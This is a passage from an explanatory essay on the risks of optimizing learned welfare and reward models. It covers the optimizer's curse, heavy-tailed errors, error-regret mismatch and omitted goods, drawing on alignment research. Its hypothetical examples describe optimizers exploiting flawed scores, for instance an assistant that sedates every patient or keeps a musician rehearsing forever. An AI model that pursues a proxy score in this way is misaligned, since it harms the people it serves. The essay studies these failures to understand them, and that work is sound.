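Better models may overcome some of these problems, but a model that learns from human judgments can also learn human errors. Suppose researchers ask many people how good life would be in some situation *x*, and train a model on their answers. Each answer has three parts:

answer = *V(x)* + *b(x)* + *s*

As before, *V(x)* is the true value of situation *x*, *b(x)* is the shared bias about it, and *s* is the individual scatter. With enough data, a model trained on people's judgments to minimize squared error will learn *V(x)* + *b(x)*. The scatter averages out, so the model can be more accurate than a typical person, but it keeps the shared bias.

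For example, a model that learned from thousands of forecasts by the students who imagined having kidney disease would be wrong by about 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for a typical student. But if researchers tested it against the average forecast of new students, it would appear almost perfect. The same limit applies to reward models, which learn from people's approval how to score an AI system's outputs.

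A model can get past this ceiling if it has evidence that doesn't share the bias, such as later reports from the people affected. The 2025 study of life satisfaction offers some support, since regressions trained on people's own reports beat language models trained mainly on text. The regressions also had the advantage of training on the same survey, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better evidence. But the language models' mistakes look like those of outsiders. They exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health, which people write about often, and gave too little weight to feeling free.

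However, later reports can't cover policies that nobody has lived under, and they can be one-sided. For example, patients who received treatment and survived may say whether they are glad of it, but those who died without treatment can't say whether they would have wanted it. A model trained on such reports would have much more data about one option than the other.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018) that even a very good model of human behaviour would not reveal what people want. A machine that knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation would still have to decide which of those actions were mistakes before it could work out what the person wanted. If it assumed there were none, it could only copy the person's choices, including the bad ones. To do better than the person, it would need a model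 of the mistakes the person makes.

Suppose a healthy man says he would rather die than live on dialysis. He may be overestimating how miserable he would be, as most healthy people do, or he may know that he would feel fine and care more about his independence than his mood. Both explanations predict the same answer, so observing his choices more closely won't show which is right. Dialysis patients' reports could show that he is probably wrong about his mood, but not how much his independence should count.

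## What happens to small errors when the best-looking option is chosen from many?

A husband who misjudges one option gives one piece of bad advice, but an optimizer may score a hundred thousand options, each with some error. Most of these errors are harmless because the optimizer acts only on the option with the highest score. However, an option is more likely to score highest if the welfare model has overestimated it. So even a model that is right on average will tend to overestimate the option the optimizer chooses.

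### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent normal errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment would be about 2.

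The general proof is short. Hold the true values fixed, suppose that each option's estimate is right on average, and let *a\** be the option with the highest estimate. Then

average of *U(a\*)* ≥ highest *V* ≥ average of *V(a\*)*

The first step holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate on average equals the option's true value. The second holds because no choice can be worth more than the best option. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

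The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values, measuring the gap between neighbours in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
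| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse will hardly affect the woman if retraining would be far better for her than the dull job. The labour ministry's assistant is more exposed to it, because many of its hundred thousand policies would do almost equally well.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse means the estimate for the chosen option is too optimistic, not that the optimizer is choosing badly. Whether the choice itself is bad depends on whether some options are harder to judge than others.

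### When every option is equally hard to judge

Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are also normally distributed, independent of the true values, and have the same spread for every option. Let the scores correlate with the true values at *r* = 0.42, the average correlation between people's ratings of their own well-being and ratings by those who know them. That figure comes from comparing different people, not one person's options, so it is only an illustration here.

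With *r* = 0.42, the errors have a standard deviation of 2.16, more than twice that of the true values. Let *mₙ* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of 1/*r*, so the highest score averages *mₙ*/*r*. An option with score *U* has an expected true value of *r*²*U*. Therefore

expected true value of the choice = *r*² × *mₙ*/*r* = *r* × *mₙ*

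| Options compared | Highest score | True value of the choice | Value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.66 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 7.72 | 1.36 | 3.24 | 1.88 |
| 100,000 | 10.46 | 1.84 | 4.39 | 2.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.58 | 2.04 | 4.86 | 2.82 |

The chosen option falls far short of its score, but it keeps getting better as the search widens. The chance that it is worse than an average option also falls, from about 25% with ten options to 7% with a thousand and 1% with a million. Regret grows only because the best available option improves faster than the chosen one. In this case, searching a very large number of options with a spouse's accuracy does no harm.

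Better judgment would still help more than a wider search. A model with a correlation of 0.84 would do as well choosing from 80 options as this one does choosing from a million.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much the winner's score exceeds its true value:

average overestimate = σ × √(1 − *r*²) × *mₙ*

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For a thousand options this comes to 6.4, the difference between 7.72 and 1.36. An overestimate of this size can do harm if the ministry compares the winner with something it already understands. If the present policy is really worth 2, replacing it with a policy that scores 7.7 looks like a huge improvement, but on average it would make people worse off.

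These results don't depend entirely on the errors being independent of the true values. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied normal errors correlated with the true values. The correlation changed how much the optimizer gained from searching harder, but the true value still rose with the score. The formula *r* × *mₙ* remains correct as long as scores and true values are jointly normal.

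### When unfamiliar options are harder to judge

Scores are rarely equally reliable. In Arbuzov's example, ten people bid at auction for an item that is worth the same to all of them. If one bidder knows the value exactly and the others make random errors, that bidder wins only when all nine others bid too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, an option that a welfare model scores reliably will often lose to equally good options that it scores unreliably.

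It can also lose to much worse options. Imagine a raffle whose winner may choose any one prize. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has an error of standard deviation 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, and the winner's estimates of their values have errors of standard deviation 4. If the choice were between the book and a single widget, the winner would prefer the book 98.5% of the time. The table shows what happens if the winner always takes the prize that looks best.

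| Widgets on offer | Average of the highest widget estimate | Chance of choosing the book | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 87% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 32% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The winner usually takes the book when there are ten widgets but almost never when there are a thousand, even though the winner judges each prize just as accurately. With more widgets, error is more likely to push at least one widget's estimate above 10. With about fifty widgets, the highest widget estimate is 10 on average, and the winner is about equally likely to choose the book or a widget.

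The ministry's assistant has plenty of evidence about a benefit scheme that many countries have used for decades, so that scheme is like the book. Untested combinations of penalties and placements are more like the widgets. The analogy fails if some untested policies are far better than anything in use, since a wide search would sometimes find them. The search does harm when the options that are hardest to judge are also mostly worse than the others.

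*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated both situations with normally distributed errors and up to 512 options. When errors were larger for better options, searching more options always improved the choice. When errors were larger for worse options, searching more often lowered the true value of the choice, in one case below that of an option picked at random. In one of the cases where the true value fell, the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83%, well above the 64% accuracy with which relatives judge which of two people is better off.

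Researchers can observe this in best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a question and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied maths and programming problems with 10,000 answers each. The reward models gave correct answers higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, so some wrong answers could reach the highest scores.

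Yano and colleagues estimate how many answers it takes for the highest-scoring wrong answer to catch up with the highest-scoring correct one:

*n\** ≈ exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 2 for correct answers and 2.5 for wrong ones. Then *n\** is *e*⁸, or about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 2.25 instead, *n\** would be about 80 trillion. So a small difference in spread can determine whether a search of a given size is safe.

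Failures seem to be uncommon in small searches. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers per question. The highest-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them involving writing computer programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked with two programs to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, choosing between even two programs did harm, and the losses reached 8 to 17 points. These results are weak evidence about a search through a hundred thousand options, where the crossover could be anywhere beyond 32.

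### When a few errors are enormous

In the raffle, the errors were normal, so extremely large ones were vanishingly rare. Statisticians say that such errors have light tails. Heavy-tailed errors are extreme more often. Formally, errors *X* have a heavy upper tail if, for every *t* > 0,

*e*^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞

This means that the chance of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential.

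Suppose an option gets a score of 20. It might be excellent, with a true value of 3 that the model overestimated by 17, or average, with a true value of 0 that the model overestimated by 20. If true values follow a standard bell curve, options worth 3 are about 90 times rarer than options worth 0. But if errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.16, as in the earlier example, an error of 17 is about 145,000 times as likely as an error of 20. The option is therefore about 1,600 times as likely to be excellent as average.

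Now suppose that errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of a large error of size *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*⁴. An error of 17 is then only about twice as likely as one of 20. The option's extreme score is therefore almost no evidence that it is good, and it is nearly 50 times as likely to be average as good.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. They imagine an optimizer that picks at random among all options with a score of at least *t*, and ask what happens as *t* rises. With heavy-tailed errors,

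average *V* of options with *U* ≥ *t* → average *V* of all options, as *t* → ∞

A sufficiently demanding optimizer therefore does no better than someone who ignores the scores. The theorem assumes that the errors are independent of the true values, that the true values have a finite average, and that very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors. The errors must also be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is huge, the cause is almost always one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that the true value of the selected options rises without limit when the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true values have no upper limit.

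"Catastrophic" here means losing all the benefit of optimization, not a disaster. But the ministry would in effect be picking a policy at random from the assistant's list. If the present policy is better than most on the list, that would be a serious loss for several million people.

Some errors fall between these two cases. If large errors become rarer at an exponential rate, Gui and colleagues show that the value of the choice rises and then levels off, assuming that true values have an upper limit. They also found that the correlation between scores and true values doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs, only how hard an optimizer can search before the effect appears. In their simulations, the heaviest-tailed errors eventually made the choice worse at all six correlations they tried. We therefore can't tell from a correlation such as 0.42 whether a wider search will help.

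If a welfare model is badly wrong only among the top 0.001% of scores, an ordinary accuracy test with a few hundred cases will almost certainly miss the problem. But the highest-scoring of 100,000 policies has about a 63% chance of falling in that range.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation is *r*, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule calls for selecting at least the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.42, the formula gives more than 100%, so no selection would be safe. The rule is too strict when errors are normally distributed, since the earlier table shows large gains at 0.42.

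### Do real errors behave like this?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. In one test, the scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, at least for ordinary texts. A scale with a fixed top, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10, also rules out infinitely large errors for any one person.

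The problem could be worse for estimates of a policy's total effect. Suppose the assistant multiplies the number of people a policy reaches by how much each gains and how long the gain lasts. If it gets each factor wrong by some percentage, the errors multiply. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail. True benefits may have a heavy tail for the same reason, in which case the theorem might not apply.

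The assumption that errors are independent of true values is also doubtful. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay about the same mathematical model, called independence implausible because a proxy typically behaves differently in different domains. For example, a welfare model might be reliable about job training but not about untried kinds of policy.

When errors depend on true value, even light-tailed errors can be dangerous. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. The model scores every option perfectly except those worth between −1 and 1, where it makes normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About one option in 800 scores above 6 because of error, while only one in a billion is worth more than 6. So selecting for very high scores yields a mediocre option, even though the model would have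 scored an excellent one perfectly. The true value of the chosen option tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better of the misjudged options still tend to score higher, but this doesn't change their conclusion.

When errors depend on the options' true value, optimization can make outcomes worse, not just cancel the gains. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the worst options get the largest overestimates. As the optimizer selects for higher scores, the true value of what it selects falls to the lowest possible level.

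### Correcting for unreliable estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism". The optimizer should treat a score as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what it expected before seeing the score. The less reliable the score, the closer the estimate should stay to that expectation, a correction statisticians call Bayesian shrinkage.

Suppose the optimizer expects options to average μ, with a standard deviation of τ, and the score *Uᵢ* of option *i* has an error of standard deviation σᵢ. If everything is normal,

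corrected estimate = μ + *wᵢ*(*Uᵢ* − μ), where *wᵢ* = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²)

In the earlier example with equally reliable scores, *w* is 0.42², or 0.176, for every option. The correction reduces the winning option's score among a thousand options from 7.72 to 1.36, which is its average true value. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so the optimizer makes the same choice and the regret is still 1.88. But the ministry would now see that its present policy, worth 2, is probably better.

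In the raffle, the correction changes the winner's choice from a widget to the book. Suppose the winner expects prizes to be worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The weight is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for the book and 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 for a widget. If the winner estimates the book at 10, the corrected estimate is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2. The highest of a thousand widget estimates averages 14, which the correction reduces to 3.6. Even with a million widgets, the winner would choose a widget only about once in 28,000 raffles.

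The same approach works for heavy-tailed errors if the assumed prior and error sizes are right. An optimizer that allowed for occasional enormous errors would treat a score of 20 as a probable error and might prefer an option that scored 5. Considering more options would then never lower the expected value of its choice, and the chosen option would, on average, be as good as estimated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of this approach for correcting the estimated effects of online experiments. In a simulation of 10,000 experiments in the paper's 2026 version, shrinkage with the right prior removed the bias however strictly the experiments were selected.

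### What the correction requires

The optimizer must know roughly how good options usually are and how reliable each score is. Suppose the raffle winner wrongly expects prizes to be worth 10 on average. The corrected estimate for the book is still 10, but the highest corrected estimate among a thousand widgets is about 10.8, so the winner usually takes a widget.

A mistake about reliability can be harder to notice, because the correction could pass every test on small raffles and still fail on a large one. Suppose the prior is right, but the winner thinks the errors for widgets have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 4. The weight for widgets is then 0.5 instead of 0.2. With ten widgets, the best corrected widget estimate averages 4.1, far below the book's 8.2. With a thousand it averages 7.5, so the winner still takes the book more often than not. With a million it averages 10.7,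 and the winner usually takes a widget.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes this objection in general terms. If the prior or the estimates of reliability contain large flaws, a wide enough search will find the options that score well because of them. Mudd and colleagues likewise warn that Bayesian methods may be especially sensitive to the prior when researchers look only at selected results. Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem in its simplest form, where the errors are just noise.

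Someone could estimate how reliable the assistant's scores are by comparing past scores with how the policies turned out. This should work well for policies like those already tried. But the *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, points out that the best actions usually lie far from those on which designers have good data. The ministry would therefore have the least evidence about reliability for the unusual policies that a wide search tends to favour.

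Biases that the model shares with the people used to check it are also hard to correct. A model that has learned healthy people's mistakes about kidney disease looks almost perfect when compared with other healthy people's forecasts, so it would seem to need hardly any correction. If the ministry checked its assistant against public opinion, it would correct the scores least where the assistant and the public made the same mistake.

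## When does a small average error guarantee a small loss?

Correcting scores for error works only if the optimizer knows roughly how its errors are distributed. Another guarantee limits the loss whatever pattern the errors follow, but it depends on the largest error among the available options, and studies of human judgment mostly report average errors.

### If every error is small

Suppose a welfare model's score is within ε of the true value for every available option. Let *a\** be the option with the highest score and *b* the option that is really best. Then

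*V(a\*)* ≥ *U(a\*)* − ε

*U(a\*)* − ε ≥ *U(b)* − ε

*U(b)* − ε ≥ *V(b)* − 2ε

The first line holds because the model overestimates *a\** by at most ε, the second because no option scores higher than *a\**, and the third because the model underestimates *b* by at most ε. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. This bound holds for any number of options, even if an adversary chose the errors.

The loss can come close to this limit. If ε is 1, an option worth 7 might score 6 while an option worth 5.1 scores 6.1, and the optimizer would lose 1.9 by choosing the second. If the labour ministry knew that its assistant was never wrong by more than half a point of life satisfaction per person, it could still choose a policy that left several million people a point worse off than the best policy would, but it could rule out a larger loss.

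The same steps show that regret is at most error(*a\**) − error(*b*). An error that is equal for every option cancels out, so the guarantee holds even when the errors are large, as long as they are similar across options.

To use the guarantee, the ministry needs a value for ε, the limit on the worst error. Correlations, success rates and average errors don't provide one, because they summarize many ordinary cases. The only certain limit comes from the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, no error can exceed 10, but an ε that large guarantees nothing about the loss.

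In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that a good proxy correlate with the true value during ordinary behaviour. They considered requiring that the proxy never be wrong by more than a fixed amount, but rejected this because in many realistic cases the two differ enormously in some situations.

In one example, a system controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers in a traffic simulator. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the system optimized average speed, this correlation broke down, and commutes became longer than when the self-driving cars imitated human drivers. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control.

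### One rarely tested option

A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), separates a model's average error from the loss at the option the optimizer picks. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the combination of low average error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every possibility, but that for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret.

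Their proofs concern sequences of decisions, but a single choice is enough to see why both results hold. Let *D(a)* be the share of test cases that involve option *a*, and let δ be the average size of the error across the test cases. Option *a* contributes *D(a)* × |error(*a*)| to that average. Its contribution can't exceed the whole, so

|error(*a*)| ≤ δ / *D(a)*

If the rarest option makes up a share *p* of the test cases, no error is larger than δ/*p*, and the earlier guarantee gives

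regret ≤ 2δ/*p*

When the data are fixed, so is *p*, and the upper bound on regret shrinks towards zero as δ does. But for any given δ, the data could include an option so rare that an enormous error on it hardly affects the average.

Suppose researchers test a welfare model on the care of 10,000 elderly patients.

| Care plan | Test cases | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | 6,000 | 7 | 7 |
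| Day centre | 3,999 | 6 | 6 |
| Permanent sedation | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The model has learned that patients who are doing well seldom complain, so it overrates the well-being of the sedated patient, who never complains. Its average error is 10/10,000, or 0.001 points, which would be remarkably low in a study of human judgment. Yet an optimizer using the model would sedate everyone, with a regret of 7. If the researchers had excluded the sedated patient as an outlier, the measured error would have been zero, and the optimizer would still have sedated everyone.

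Here the formula guarantees only that regret is at most 20, which is useless on a ten-point scale. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. For the ministry's hundred thousand policies, it would have to be below 0.000005, even if the tests covered all the policies equally. In the 2025 study of life satisfaction, the best language models' average error was 1.57 points, about 300,000 times that last limit.

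This is a worst case, because it allows all of the error to fall on a single option. Real models usually make moderate errors on many options, and a wide search can do a lot of good when the errors are of that kind. So a ministry that can't meet the requirement won't necessarily suffer a large loss, but it can't tell from the average error whether it will.

If the average error in the tests is δ, and the optimizer never takes an option more than *k* times as often as that option appears in the tests, then the optimizer's average error is at most *k*δ. A husband who recommends the kinds of things people already do has a small *k*, so a small δ keeps his average error small. In the example, the optimizer takes sedation 10,000 times as often as it appears in the tests, so its average error is 10, compared with 0.001 in the tests.

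Whether an optimizer finds the rare option depends on how it searches. An assistant that scores every option will find it. But developers usually train language models by having them produce answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely, so an answer that the model hardly ever produces has little influence on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified model and for a limited time, wrong scores on improbable answers barely change the outcome of training, even if the training takes every possible answer into account.

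The protection weakens quickly as training continues. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the simplest settings, the formula guarantees that the final probabilities shift by at most 1% if the wrongly scored answers start with a combined probability below about one in 2 million. After twice as much training, the same guarantee requires a starting probability below one in 50 billion.

Shang and colleagues also found that some scoring errors help training. Training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that the model already gives often, and scoring those answers too low pushes the model towards better ones. A scoring model with a larger average error can therefore sometimes produce better results. None of this protects the ministry if its assistant generates a hundred thousand policies and picks the one with the highest score.

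### Misreading people's choices

A model that learns what people want by watching what they do may predict their behaviour almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about their goals.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied an observer who assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what is better for them, and who infers the goals that would make their observed choices most likely. They proved that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small mistake about how people behave can make the squared error in the inferred goals more than half its maximum possible value.

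Their example involves a single choice, a number from 0 to 1, which we can imagine as the share of her time a woman gives to work. The observer sees her choose exactly 1 and concludes that she loves work. In fact she prefers leisure but has an odd attraction to numbers very close to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the attraction affects fewer than one in a thousand of her choices. The observer's model of her behaviour is then almost exactly right, although the one choice the observer saw is among the few it gets wrong.

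Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly where the observer happens to look. Under a further assumption they proved a much more encouraging result:

average squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model of behaviour

The error in the model of behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant *c* measures how sharply people's choices reveal their goals. Under this result, a more accurate model of behaviour reliably leads to better estimates of what people want.

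The assumption is roughly that if an action becomes less likely as a person cares more about something, it never becomes more likely again as they care even more. This often holds, but not always. For example, someone who cares little about money may turn down overtime, someone who cares more would accept it, and someone who cares a great deal may turn it down because they have already taken a better-paid second job.

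Hong and colleagues tested the idea with ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed. The closer the observer's model was to how they actually played, the more accurately the observer inferred where they were trying to land. This is good evidence for cases where the goal is a single number, but a person's idea of a good life is much harder to summarize.

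Even the encouraging result from Hong and colleagues limits only the error in the inferred goals, not the loss from acting on them. They chose to measure error in the goals because small differences in goals can lead to large losses in some environments, so no limit on the loss is possible without knowing where the optimizer will act.

The kind of mistake the observer expects people to make also matters. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), wrongly assuming that people were roughly rational harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. An observer who assumes they considered both will conclude that they value the two rewards about equally. An assistant could make this mistake about a woman who takes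 a dull job without thinking beyond next month's rent.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more common confusion. People choose many things for what they lead to, and a model may wrongly count those things as enjoyable in themselves.

In a version of their example, a musician has about a hundred ordinary days, each worth 0 to her, then a rehearsal day she dislikes, worth −1, and then a concert worth 20. Over the 102 days she averages 19/102, or about 0.19 a day. Her assistant sees that she chooses to rehearse and scores a rehearsal day at +1. It is right about every other kind of day, so its average error over her ordinary life is 2/102, or about 0.02.

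If the assistant plans her life as before, the average score is 21/102, or 0.21 a day. If it has her rehearse every day and never give a concert, the score is 1. So the assistant chooses endless rehearsal, and her real average falls to −1, the worst any plan could produce. Marklund and colleagues proved that in their example even a very slight confusion of means with ends leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

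A common way of training reward models can make them confuse promising situations with good ones. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they consider only what happens in the clips. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the model learns to reward situations for what usually follows them. A ministry's assistant trained this way might keep people on training courses indefinitely, because people in its data who enrol usually end up better off.

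### When the score leaves out something people value

A welfare model can also be accurate in tests because something it ignores hardly varied in them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied an optimizer with limited resources whose score omits some of the goods that people care about. They proved that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were above that level, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a good that counts, and raise the score.

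Take two goods, comfort (*x*) and company (*y*), which together determine how well someone's life goes:

*V* = *x* + *y*, with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and neither good below 0

Because resources are limited, each extra unit of a good uses twice as much of them as the previous one. Suppose everyone in the test data has between 2.9 and 3.1 units of company. A model that ignores company and scores every life at *x* + 3 is never wrong by more than 0.1 on this data. The table shows what happens when an optimizer uses this model, starting from 3 units of each good.

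| Comfort | Company | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 7.20 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 7.25 | 4.25 |

At first the optimizer uses spare resources, and life improves. Then it starts taking resources from company, and in the last step it gives up 0.70 units of company for 0.05 of comfort. The best possible life has about 3.32 units of each good and is worth 6.64, so the regret is about 2.4, even though no error in the tests exceeded 0.1.

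The loss depends on how far company can fall. If it could fall to −10, the optimizer would push it there to raise comfort to 4.32, and the true value would be −5.68. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any given level, a condition mathematicians call compactness. For any given amount of harm, optimizing the incomplete score eventually does at least that much if an omitted good can fall low enough. Their simulation of a recommendation system had four goods, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Optimizing a score that included any two of them eventually left overall utility lower than at the start.

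The table adapts a two-good example from *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth. Neth accepts the result about omitted goods but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining the harm. In one way it is too weak, because it can hold even when optimizing the incomplete score helps. For example, someone who starts with 2 units of each good has a life worth 4 and ends up at 4.25. The theorem implies harm only if the omitted good can fall far enough, which may not be possible.

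The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Suppose we rescale the true values so that no life is worth less than 0, without changing which lives are better. Compactness now fails, but the optimizer still takes away all the company and makes life worse than it was at 3 and 3.

Neth suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when people today have more than the minimum of some omitted good and any world with the minimum of that good would be worse than today's. It holds for someone who starts with 3 units of each good but not for someone who starts with 2. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but this makes it easy to apply. The ministry can ask whether people would be worse off than now if they had no company at all, however comfortable they were. If so, optimizing comfort alone will eventually harm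 them. Neth acknowledges that the result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

Both versions also assume that reducing an omitted good always frees resources for the others, which is often false in human lives. Loneliness may make people ill and therefore less comfortable, so an optimizer that maximized only comfort would preserve some company. The amount would depend on how much company contributed to comfort, regardless of how much people valued company itself.

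In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that adding company to the score, and then anything else that turns out to be missing, can make a fixed goal safe for an extremely capable optimizer. Designers can rule out any particular failure once they have noticed it, but there may be far too many possible failures to list. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is harmless, and the danger comes from the optimizer's competence.

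They proved a lower limit on how much information about people's values the score must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ *K*/*p*

Here *p* is a capable optimizer's chance of bringing about a given outcome if it tries, for the outcome where that chance is highest. *K* measures how much better the results must be than those of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Suppose *p* is one in a million, the results must be worth at least 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01. *K* is then about 2.3 bits, and the score needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up.

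Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts of information by supposing that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes. Picking out a safe outcome takes that much only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, although describing one in full might well. If one in a hundred were safe, picking one out would take about seven bits. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version lets knowledge carry over within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People's knowledge of welfare clearly carries over further, since someone who has seen one famine knows that another would be bad.

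### Lives outside the tested range

How well such knowledge applies to a new option depends on how that option differs from the cases in the tests. If countries had only ever paid a benefit of £200 or £220 a month, £212 would be new but easy to judge. The studies of human accuracy cover people with ordinary minds in existing societies. The questions were about how much a partner likes the pub, whether a patient would want to be resuscitated, or what mood someone would be in the next day. An optimizer with enough power over people's lives would also have kinds of options that none of these studies included.

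Some of those options would change how people's minds work. An implant might, for example, remove boredom, grief or anxiety. In ordinary life, cheerful people usually have something to be cheerful about, such as good health or close friends, so a judge who relies on cheerfulness will be right fairly often. The implant would break this connection, as sedation did in the care example. A model of momentary feelings would score the implant highly, and might be correct if well-being means momentary feelings. A model of preference fulfilment would need a rule for whether to count what people wanted before the implant or after it, and no accuracy test has shown that spouses or language models can tell which is right. Yudkowsky's mind that never gets bored is an extreme case, since everyone whose happiness we have judged could get bored.

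Other options would leave people's minds unchanged but put them in unfamiliar circumstances, such as a childhood spent mostly with artificial companions, or a society without paid work. Unemployed people report lower life satisfaction in surveys, but they live among people with jobs. If nobody worked, the stigma of unemployment might disappear, but people might also lose the company of colleagues. A model trained on data from today's unemployed could therefore overestimate or underestimate how satisfied people would be. Even a familiar intervention can have unfamiliar effects when everyone receives it. For example, a training course may help Ruth get a job mainly because the other applicants haven't taken it.

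People can misjudge well-being even when the options are much less strange than this. Healthy people expected dialysis patients to be miserable, for example, and researchers could discover the error by asking the patients. But researchers couldn't ask anyone about life with the implant until somebody had it. Even then, a person who can no longer feel dissatisfied may report being satisfied whatever has happened to them, so the usual measure of well-being would fail along with the model.

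Severe pain and hunger would presumably still be bad in a society without work, so people may be fairly good at recognizing terrible lives even in unfamiliar worlds. But an optimizer that has excluded the terrible options still has to rank the rest, and the right ranking depends on, for instance, how much company a person should give up for a life without anxiety.

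## What has happened when systems were optimized for people's approval or satisfaction?

Nobody has yet let an optimizer run a labour ministry based on its estimates of people's well-being, but companies and researchers have optimized many systems for cruder measures, such as whether people approve of an answer or click on a post. Several of these systems improved at first, and some then got worse by other measures while their scores kept rising.

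### Rising scores and falling quality

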